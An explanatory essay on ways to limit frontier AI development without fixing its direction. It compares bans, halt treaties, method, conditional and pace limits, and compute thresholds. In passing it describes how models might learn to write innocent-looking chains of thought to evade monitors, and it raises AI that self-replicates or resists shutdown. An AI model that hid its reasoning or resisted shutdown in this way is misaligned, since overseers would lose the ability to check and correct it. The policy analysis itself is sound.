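# Setting limits on frontier AI research without choosing its direction

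## What it means to limit the paths of AI research and leave the direction open

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the research that produces them. A few companies do most of this research, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and so far they have largely decided for themselves what to build next and how fast. On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies published proposals for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a law letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according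 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Both proposals would restrict how AI develops without settling what kind of AI people should end up with.

Here, a limit is an agreed rule that excludes some ways of developing AI and leaves the choice among the rest open. A research direction is a line of AI research defined by the kind of system it aims at or the method it uses. A development pathway is a sequence of steps that research could follow over time. Many pathways can lead in the same direction. For example, a company can build the same research assistant in one year or in five, with or without outside testing. Limits apply to pathways, and those that stay within the limits are called bounded pathways. A direction remains open as long as at least one usable bounded pathway leads towards it.

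### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer assembles a huge body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts well which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the resulting model can produce text like almost anything on the web and can assign a probability to every continuation. Nobody designs its individual skills. *Keep the Future Human* recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-4 just to generate text accurately, and the model turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. This makes it awkward to write a limit, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after making it.

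Two numbers describe pretraining. Training compute counts the arithmetic operations that went into the model, in a unit called FLOP (floating-point operations), and so measures effort. Log-perplexity measures the outcome: the model's average error in predicting the next token, on text that the developer kept out of the training data. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually occurs in a test text, p₂ to the second, and so on up to the last of N tokens, then

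log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would score 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would score 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. He proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, but stressed that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

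After pretraining, the developer shapes this general imitator into something people can use, a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training also produced reasoning models, which write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

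How much each stage contributes is disputed. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later techniques as ways to draw it out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, looked at the same figures and saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, a rule that tracked only pretraining would have missed most of that progress.

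A company usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. Starting pretraining, deploying a model internally and releasing it are separate decisions. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

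The internal stage is easy to overlook from outside, but it is especially important because researchers use each new model to help build the next. *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026) relays Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The process is full when no human takes part. Amodei wrote that models could not yet build their successors without people but might be able to in the near future.

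Altman said in September 2026 that earlier company safety frameworks had focused on the deployment of finished models and much less on what happens during their development, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. A rule that first applies at release cannot affect what a model has already contributed to its successor.

### The directions now in competition

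At least five research directions compete for money, computing power and talent. General autonomous agents carry out long tasks of almost any kind on their own, operating a computer much as an employee would. Automated AI research uses such agents to develop AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, OpenAI named "Build an automated AI researcher" as one of its three core goals in June 2026, but warned in the same post that "entirely automating everything" would be dangerous.

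Other directions would give AI systems less autonomy. Non-agentic systems for science would propose hypotheses, predict experimental results and answer questions, but would not pursue goals or take actions of their own. Narrow tools serve a single field, such as predicting protein shapes, and *Keep the Future Human* compares their predictability and range to those of conventional software.

Other systems are built to keep their reasoning readable, so that people can check the chain of thought for signs of trouble. Current models allow this to some degree, but Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported Brockman's warning that such monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out.

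These directions overlap. An automated researcher is one kind of agent, and a developer could build either with or without readable reasoning. Some directions also have advantages over others, and there are signs that research is already narrowing. But the directions differ enough that the choice among them matters, and much public discussion of AI leaves that choice out.

### Stirling's argument about direction

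Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, has worked on this omission since the 1990s, mostly with cases from energy, farming and health. In *Towards innovation democracy?* (2014), he describes innovation as continually branching pathways, a process closer to evolution than to a race along one track. The pathways in any field differ in their benefits and harms, and in who wins and who loses. Resources spent on one are not available for others. In the earlier *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009), he argued that a globalising world cannot realise every feasible pathway and that some crowd out alternatives. They can also produce lock-in, where past investment makes one technology hard to leave even if another would be better. So societies choose a direction whether or not anyone deliberates about it.

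Describing research as a race obscures the choice of direction, because people then ask how fast the research is going and who is ahead. They seldom ask "which way?", "who says?" and "why?", and anyone who does risks looking like an opponent of technology in general. Stirling gives asbestos, lead in petrol, thalidomide and chlorofluorocarbons as examples of the harm this neglect has done. Firms and governments pursued all four energetically and recognised their harms late. These cases show that a field can move quickly in a bad direction. But they were chosen in hindsight, so they give little help in identifying which of today's directions is bad, and Stirling himself holds that no single scientific method can calculate the right balance among them.

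His argument carries over to AI fairly directly. A race needs a finishing line, and AI companies set their own, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) found no agreed definition of the term. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google's refers to most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Vu Khan also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. They argue that a company's definition affects what observers measure and which problems the company can put off. They reject the assumption that AI had to arrive at its present form, and look for the decisions and dead ends along the way.

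An obvious reply is that the race to build advanced AI is real. Amodei holds that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and OpenAI's leaders describe the technology as vital to national security. This competition does not make the current direction of research inevitable, but it makes it harder for one company to change direction alone, since a company that turns towards narrow tools may lose ground to its rivals. The choice of direction therefore depends less on any single developer than on a group that can agree on common rules and keep to them.

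Stirling describes such choices as being closed down or opened up. Closing down means narrowing attention and resources to the pathway that the most powerful interests favour, often by presenting it as the only realistic one. Opening up means bringing the alternatives back into view, along with the uncertainties and values behind each of them. One of his examples of closing down is the technology "roadmap", which nearly always shows a single route instead of the many that a map would show.

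In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) he separates three ideas that policy documents tend to run together:

- Directing innovation is driving research towards an end that someone has already fixed. A company that buys more chips to get its automated researcher sooner is directing innovation.
- The direction of innovation concerns steering among pathways towards ends that people choose more openly. A government that moved its research money from general agents to medical tools would be changing the direction.
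- Directionality is the wider fact that many ends and many pathways are possible at once, and attending to it means weighing and supporting several of them together.

He uses terms from physics to explain the difference. Speed is a scalar, which has only a magnitude, while innovation is a vector, which also has a direction. He says the three ideas overlap. The paper is openly political and traces the picture of innovation as a single track to what he calls colonial modernity, but a reader can reject that diagnosis and still use the distinctions.

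### Three ways to treat competing directions

A society can treat the directions of AI research in the same three ways that a town can treat construction. The town council can decide that the town needs a concert hall and commission one. It can let landowners build whatever is profitable. Or it can pass a building code that limits height and requires fire exits and sound foundations, then let owners choose whether to build a house, a school or a shop, in brick or in timber.

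A public authority that picks a goal can concentrate money and talent on it, and voters know whom to blame. But the authority has to know in advance which goal is worth pursuing, and its priorities may be narrow. Stirling observes that military research is the largest single area of public research spending, in Britain and worldwide, while work on less violent ways of settling conflicts gets comparatively little. He adds that powerful companies, like governments, can have poor or self-serving foresight.

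When the direction of AI research is left to developers and markets, customers can choose only among the products that companies have already decided to develop. OpenAI argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But OpenAI shut down video generation to concentrate on a personal assistant and on AI that solves hard problems for its users. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company would not have enough computing power even for those two. The decision may have been sound business, but it was also about the direction of AI research, and the public had no part in it.

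Markets can also produce results that no participant wanted. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's own views, imagines companies whose AI systems do nearly everything better without human involvement. Each company's managers have a strong incentive to stop intervening, and if they all do, people lose their leading place in the economy although nobody voted for it. The thought experiment shows how a series of sensible private decisions could lead in a direction that few people would have chosen, but it does not estimate how likely that outcome is.

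Limits on AI research work like a building code. OpenAI wrote in 2023, in *governance of superintelligence*, that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Its November 2026 essay asks for standards that "accommodate different technical approaches". This approach is attractive because it requires less agreement and less foresight than a common goal would. People who want different things from AI may still agree on a few outcomes to avoid, as neighbours with opposite tastes in architecture can agree on fire exits.

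Any limit affects some research directions more than others. A ban on full recursive self-improvement would rule out the most fully automated AI research but barely affect narrow tools. A cap on training compute would most affect researchers who rely on the largest models. "Leaving the direction open" can therefore only mean that several substantially different directions remain possible and that someone has the resources to pursue them.

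Stirling's 2024 paper warns about policies that only exclude options. He argues that when climate campaigns concentrated on ending fossil fuels, too few people were comparing the replacements. This gave established interests room to promote nuclear power and carbon capture, which he considers plainly worse than other options. Many energy analysts would dispute his ranking, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on it. Once a rule removes one option, the best-funded of those remaining can win by default and look inevitable afterwards. In AI, a ban on one kind of system could lead the field to adopt whatever the largest companies had planned next.

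If limits on frontier AI work like a building code, they would have to leave a real choice of direction, rule out something that would otherwise be built, and be enforceable. A code that only one design can meet effectively chooses the building, a code that every planned tower already meets changes nothing, and a code without inspectors binds only honest builders. Limits on frontier AI would be harder to enforce than most building codes, because a handful of companies both build the systems and control most of the information an inspector would need. Can limits meet all three requirements at once?

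## Choosing the kind of limit

Suppose several governments worry that AI systems will soon build their own successors without human involvement. They could ban such systems (a prohibition), allow them once a developer has shown that certain safeguards work (a conditional limit), forbid particular ways of building them (a method limit), or slow the work down so that people can check each step (a pace limit). These limits address the same worry but leave different research directions open. Each has advocates, and other writers think governments should set no such limits yet.

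### Prohibitions

The best-known proposal for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 71,000. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

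The ban would remain until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. The text does not specify who would judge either condition. Its stated purpose is to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which is a more modest aim than that of a draft law. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists a politically mixed group of first signatories, from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Several of them argue that people would lose little from a ban, because controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education would bring the benefits they want.

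The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because a developer can try to meet a safety requirement but can't produce public consent through engineering.

A month earlier, more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders had backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urging governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, reasoned that if nations cannot yet agree on what they want from AI, they "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

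eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* explains that the lines would cover both what AI systems may do and what people may do with them. A rule against letting any AI system launch nuclear weapons restricts a use without closing any research direction, while a rule against systems that can copy themselves onto other computers restricts what developers may build. The experts' call leaves governments to choose the lines, so its effect on the direction of AI depends almost entirely on negotiations that had not yet taken place.

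Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, would ban more than the Statement does. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), he wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI as well as to superintelligence. He defines AGI by its high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence rather than as "human-level", which leaves open which humans and which skills. He wants to keep out the combination of all three properties. A program that predicts protein shapes may be very capable, but it is neither general nor autonomous. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to do instead, he urges people to "build many other forms of AI" and the institutions to manage them, so that AI remains a human tool. He therefore pairs his prohibition with a preferred direction, which the Statement's one sentence does not do.

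### Being able to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has made the most detailed case for stopping frontier work altogether. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by its Technical Governance Team, distinguishes a "Halt" from an "Off Switch". A Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field can justify confidence that resuming will not risk catastrophe, which could take decades. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a halt possible. The team wants both, but argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want the world to be able to call one.

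A draft treaty by members of the same team makes clearer what this would involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. People could keep using existing models, and developers of application-specific systems such as self-driving cars would be explicitly exempt. To verify compliance with the cap, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

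The treaty would also restrict research, though its drafters call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include them because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a developer would need only 1/27 of the computation to reach the same level, and the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to less than one chip (16/27) to give the same protection. A single invention can also bring a large gain. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The coalition would therefore ban research that advances general capabilities, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist.

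Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the United States' lead and create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse, such as systems for tracking researchers. They answer that an aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the goals its makers intend) could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

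The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how likely disaster is. The drafters hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey that asked respondents from leading AI conferences what would happen if AI came to outperform people at every task, and 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Serious worry is therefore common among researchers, though most respondents gave a lower figure. These estimates are opinions, and nobody can check them against experience.

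### Limits on method, conditions and pace

A method limit restricts how developers build a system, whatever the system can do. In March 2026 a coalition of unions, religious groups, AI safety organisations and others published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which says that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", command weapons of mass destruction or prevent people from shutting them down. Banning autonomous self-improvement would come close to banning full recursive self-improvement. The argument for such a ban is that people could lose the chance to intervene. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI systems took over AI research, they might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years.

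Another method limit would require developers to keep models' chains of thought readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at several AI companies and research institutes, urged developers to track how well people can follow a model's reasoning and to weigh that when they train and deploy it. A binding version would rule out designs that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers rather than words. It would also have to cover training. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing how it acts, and inspectors would then learn little from reading it.

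Inspectors can check some limits on methods without first measuring what a model can do, which helps when nobody can predict its abilities in advance. But methods change, and researchers may later produce the ability that prompted the limit by a new method that the limit doesn't cover.

Conditional limits let a developer cross a line after showing that specified safeguards work. Many are if-then commitments, which require the developer to have certain protections in place before going further once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The Statement has conditions too, but they would lift its ban for everyone at once, whereas each developer satisfies a conditional limit separately, model by model. Conditional limits formally leave every research direction open, but some systems are easier to test than others. A tool with one task has a clear standard of success, while a general agent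 can fail in ways that no tester thought of. If nobody knows how to show that a safeguard for general agents works, a conditional limit effectively prohibits those agents.

A pace limit restricts how fast development may proceed, for instance by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. It leaves every research direction open, including those that lead to dangerous systems. Ten steps with a six-month wait after each take at least five years but lead to the same result. The delay is valuable only if people use it to test systems, prepare defences or change direction, and Scher and colleagues doubt that even a five-year pause would be long enough to solve alignment.

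### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would put off restrictions of this kind and use the time to prepare governments to regulate well. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. They also assume that a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

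If the second assumption is right, detailed rules written now will probably be wrong. They give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to anticipate home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Rules are also hard to remove. They argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But they do not think the market can handle everything, and they point out that few people would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

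So governments should collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, evaluate models, help companies guard their secrets and hire many more experts. Where rules are necessary, they recommend if-then commitments and definitions that an agency can update. They say most of these steps would hardly slow innovation. For example, a US reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have had about five companies each send one email every few months. "Radical" refers to spending: given the stakes, they would fund a measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 95% chance of wasting the money.

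They take up several objections:

- Officials who gain new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can supervise the officials, and that information-gathering and hiring are not powers to forbid anything.
- Flexible rules give the public less say, because an agency can change them without a vote. They accept a trade-off here, and argue that an unprepared government would be more likely to resort to undemocratic emergency measures.
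- A government could turn its capacity against political opponents. For this reason they deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list.
- Private regulators might do the job better. They agree that private bodies have a role, but someone has to license and supervise those bodies, and only governments can compel a company that refuses.

MIRI's researchers think waiting is dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late. Once a dangerous model exists, the government must also control how people run it, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places and become harder to track. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that its authors had seen no credible account of how light regulation could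 remain stable as AI grew in military and economic importance.

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both think that preparation takes years and should start now. Winter and Bullock want trained officials and good information, and MIRI's team also wants the ability to find and control the chips. Winter and Bullock value keeping options open so highly that they have some reason to want an off switch too. But a registry of every large collection of AI chips gives a government much more power than an email every few months does, and they also consider a treaty against frontier development bad policy. They doubt that restricting research in democracies would reduce the danger while authoritarian states carried on. That objection applies most strongly to national bans. A treaty that included China would largely answer it, but they see no realistic chance of one soon.

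### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of restrictions for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a transformative technology comparable to electricity or the internet, one that will spread slowly through society and is likely to remain under human control. They note that policymakers face a dilemma, because a government would centralise control of AI to contain a possible superintelligence, but that concentration of power is one of the main things to fear if AI is a normal technology.

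Narayanan and Kapoor do not think probabilities can settle this. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction have neither basis, and forecasters differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions were false. They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

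Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to dangerous materials, whether or not an attacker has used AI. They can guard against cyberattacks by paying people who report flaws and helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses before attackers do. Many such measures would be worthwhile whatever AI becomes. Others, such as encouraging developers to release models openly, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. They recommend these too, with caution and readiness to change course.

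They most oppose nonproliferation, their name for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and enforcement would have to become harsher each year. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all, as happened with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The concern about a shared flaw applies more to licensing a few companies than to banning everyone, because a worldwide halt would not hand the frontier to licensed firms. Enforcing a halt would still become harder as training costs fell.

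Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs unusually good reasons: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. A ban on superintelligence clearly meets the first description. The second is less clear, because the Statement's supporters fear that developers will lose control of what they build, and in that case the ban burdens the people who would cause the harm. Whether the ban bypasses normal lawmaking depends on who enacts it.

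In the follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed with them that AI affects jobs slowly but disagreed about its risks. He argued that a technology whose dangerous abilities surprise even its developers is not normal. They replied that software tools had for years been better than people at finding security flaws, and that defenders had adopted these tools. They conceded that the change had been painful and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

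Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Others may favour attackers at first and defenders eventually. Even if every critical computer system can be made secure, AI may be able to attack before the repairs are finished. The writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the comparison with electricity. She allows that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but denies that a gradual start makes a technology normal. She thinks their policy conclusions may still be correct, since an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

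The dispute is about how much warning defenders will get. Resilience suits dangers that arrive as a series of limited harms, because defenders can learn from each one. If the first serious failure were a system that nobody could shut down, they would have no chance to apply what they learned. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could find out. Being ready to change course is a sensible reply only if the change can still succeed when the warning comes.

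### Working backwards from the outcomes to avoid

In the 1990s, climate researchers developed a method for this kind of problem that became the tolerable windows approach. Standard cost-benefit analysis put a price on climate damage and calculated one best path for emissions, so the answer depended on prices that people disputed. In 1995, the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed starting with outcomes it judged intolerable, including warming of more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level and warming faster than 0.2°C per decade, and then determining which emissions would avoid them. Gerhard Petschel-Held, Thomas Bruckner and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research worked out the mathematics.

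Write x(t) for the state of the world at time t, and u(t) for what people choose to do. A model f describes how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

Let K be the set of tolerable states. A path is admissible if its state x(t) stays inside K at every moment up to a chosen horizon. The analyst looks for all the admissible paths and leaves the choice among them to politics. In AI, these would be the bounded pathways.

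Being inside K today does not guarantee that it is possible to stay there. In an invented case, the ceiling is 2.0°C, the world has been warming by 0.3°C per decade, and people can reduce that rate by at most 0.1°C each decade. Once they begin, the following decades add 0.2, 0.1 and then 0°C, or 0.3°C in all. If they begin at 1.6°C, warming stops at 1.9°C. If they begin at 1.8°C, they have not yet broken the limit, but warming will reach at least 2.1°C. The latest they can begin and stay within the ceiling is 1.7°C. If they have not begun by then, every path open to them breaks the limit, even though they are still below 2.0°C.

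The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and its drafters also consider it morally undesirable to monitor ordinary people's computers. A coalition that capped computation but left research on algorithms free would satisfy both aims at first. But if the computation needed for dangerous training continued to fall by two thirds a year, that training would eventually fit on consumer machines, and the coalition would have to monitor them or give up the cap. It could avoid this choice only by restricting the research early, and other people might consider freedom of research something that no government may sacrifice.

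Winter and Bullock's strategy of keeping options open by waiting works only as long as each option remains usable. A government that spends five years training inspectors gains nothing if dangerous models are on thousands of private computers by then.

The method transfers to AI only in part. Climate scientists have physical models that link emissions to temperature, with known margins of error. AI has no comparable f. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so an analyst can't calculate the window and can only leave a margin and argue about its size. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in K. Narayanan and Kapoor would surely include a limit on the concentration of power, which would rule out some paths that someone worried only about superintelligence would accept.

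### What each form leaves open

The table applies the forms of limit to five research directions. "Open" means the rule permits the work, whether or not anyone would pay for it.

| Rule | General agents | Automated AI research | Non-agentic science systems | Narrow tools | Systems with readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Open below the line | Open below the line | Open below the line | Open | Open below the line |
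| Ban on AGI as well | Closed at high ability | Closed at high ability | Open below superintelligence | Open | Open below AGI |
| Halt above 10²⁴ FLOP, with research bans | Existing and small models | Closed | Small or specialised models | Open | Existing and small models |
| Ban on full recursive self-improvement | Open | Open if people take part | Open | Open | Open |
| Readable reasoning required | Open if readable | Open if readable | Open if readable | Depends on exemptions | Open |
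| Conditional limit | Open once safeguards work | Open once safeguards work | Open once safeguards work | Mostly open | Open once safeguards work |
| Pace limit | Open, but slower | Open, but slower | Open, but slower | Mostly open | Open, but slower |
| No limits yet | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

This comparison omits the call for red lines because governments would first have to choose the lines. Of the remaining proposals, the halt rules out the most research and the pace limit the least. A ban on full recursive self-improvement would allow almost all research but rule out something a company might really build. OpenAI could still pursue its automated researcher under that ban, as long as people continued to take part.

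A developer could obey a rule requiring a human to "take part" without changing anything, by having one employee approve each new model without reading about it. The Declaration's phrase "autonomously self-improve" has the same weakness.

"Superintelligence" is no better defined. The Statement's introduction refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release requires only "most cognitive tasks". Suppose examiners gave a model 100 such tasks and it clearly beat the best human on 80 of them. The press release's definition would make the model superintelligent and therefore illegal, while the Statement's description would let its developer keep improving it. Neither document lists the tasks or sets a margin of victory, so a regulator could not prove a violation until a system was far beyond any reasonable line. An official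 who disliked a particular company could also use this vagueness to claim a violation well before that point. Aguirre's three properties are an improvement, since a regulator would at least know what to examine, but someone still has to decide how much autonomy is "high".

Precise rules can cause a different problem when several apply together. Each may leave several directions open, but the combination can leave only one. This could happen if the ban on AGI were combined with a strict requirement for readable reasoning that mistakenly covered narrow tools. The ban would rule out highly capable general agents and the automated researchers that depend on them. The reasoning requirement would rule out tools such as protein predictors, which produce no written reasoning. Only non-agentic systems that explain themselves in words would remain at the frontier, even though that direction was not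 stated in either rule and nobody voted for it.

Unlike an ordinary prohibition, a whitelist forbids every method it does not list, including methods that nobody has invented yet. MIRI's drafters accept this because unexpected methods are among the things they most want to stop. The whitelist is the most restrictive part of their plan for anyone who hopes to keep several research directions open.

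One of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is that AI development "must not severely limit humanity's future options". Others exclude superintelligence, self-improving designs, AI that deserves legal personhood and AI that makes its users dependent, and the preamble praises controllable tools that extend what people can do. Most of the principles are reasonable individually, but together they describe a particular kind of AI, which the signatories openly say they want. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to specify in advance where the restrictions would end. A group that wants to set limits without choosing the direction needs to do this, and to check what its full list of rules still permits each time it adds one.

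## Setting thresholds and waiting periods

Nearly every limit in these proposals needs a number before anyone can apply it. A regulator who wants to restrict the most capable models has to know which models those are, and a company that must wait before using a new model has to know how many days to wait. A threshold is the measured value at which a limit or a duty begins to apply. Ideally, a threshold would track danger closely, and developers would know before they started building a model whether it would cross the threshold. In practice, the measures that developers can calculate early are only loosely related to danger, and the measures that track it more closely become available late.

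### Training compute

Training compute is the usual choice because a developer can calculate it in advance. A common estimate for a language model is

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6 × (10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³).

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't ban such models, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as much. A badly placed threshold would do far more damage in the treaty, because in the Act it only causes extra work.

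Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which accompanied Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also begins with compute. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), outside testers would have to examine every frontier model above a compute threshold, and the government could block a release if the tests showed it was unsafe. This is a sensible use of a crude measure, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would pay for some unnecessary tests but could continue the research.

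A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to about a third of its previous level each year, as Scher and colleagues expect, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now will take 3.7 × 10²³ in three years. A developer could then stay just below 10²⁵ FLOP and still build a model that would need 2.7 × 10²⁶ with today's methods, so the threshold would miss more dangerous models. Cheaper chips also mean that more companies can afford to exceed the threshold with ordinary models that are nowhere near the frontier.

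The training total also leaves out the computation a model uses to reason at run time. A model needs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter to produce one token, so the 100-billion-parameter model above uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong.

### Measuring the company or testing the model

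Because of such difficulties, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. They point out that a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities also depend on the computing power available to run it. A legislature could let an agency update the compute threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the agency to find that difficult too. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

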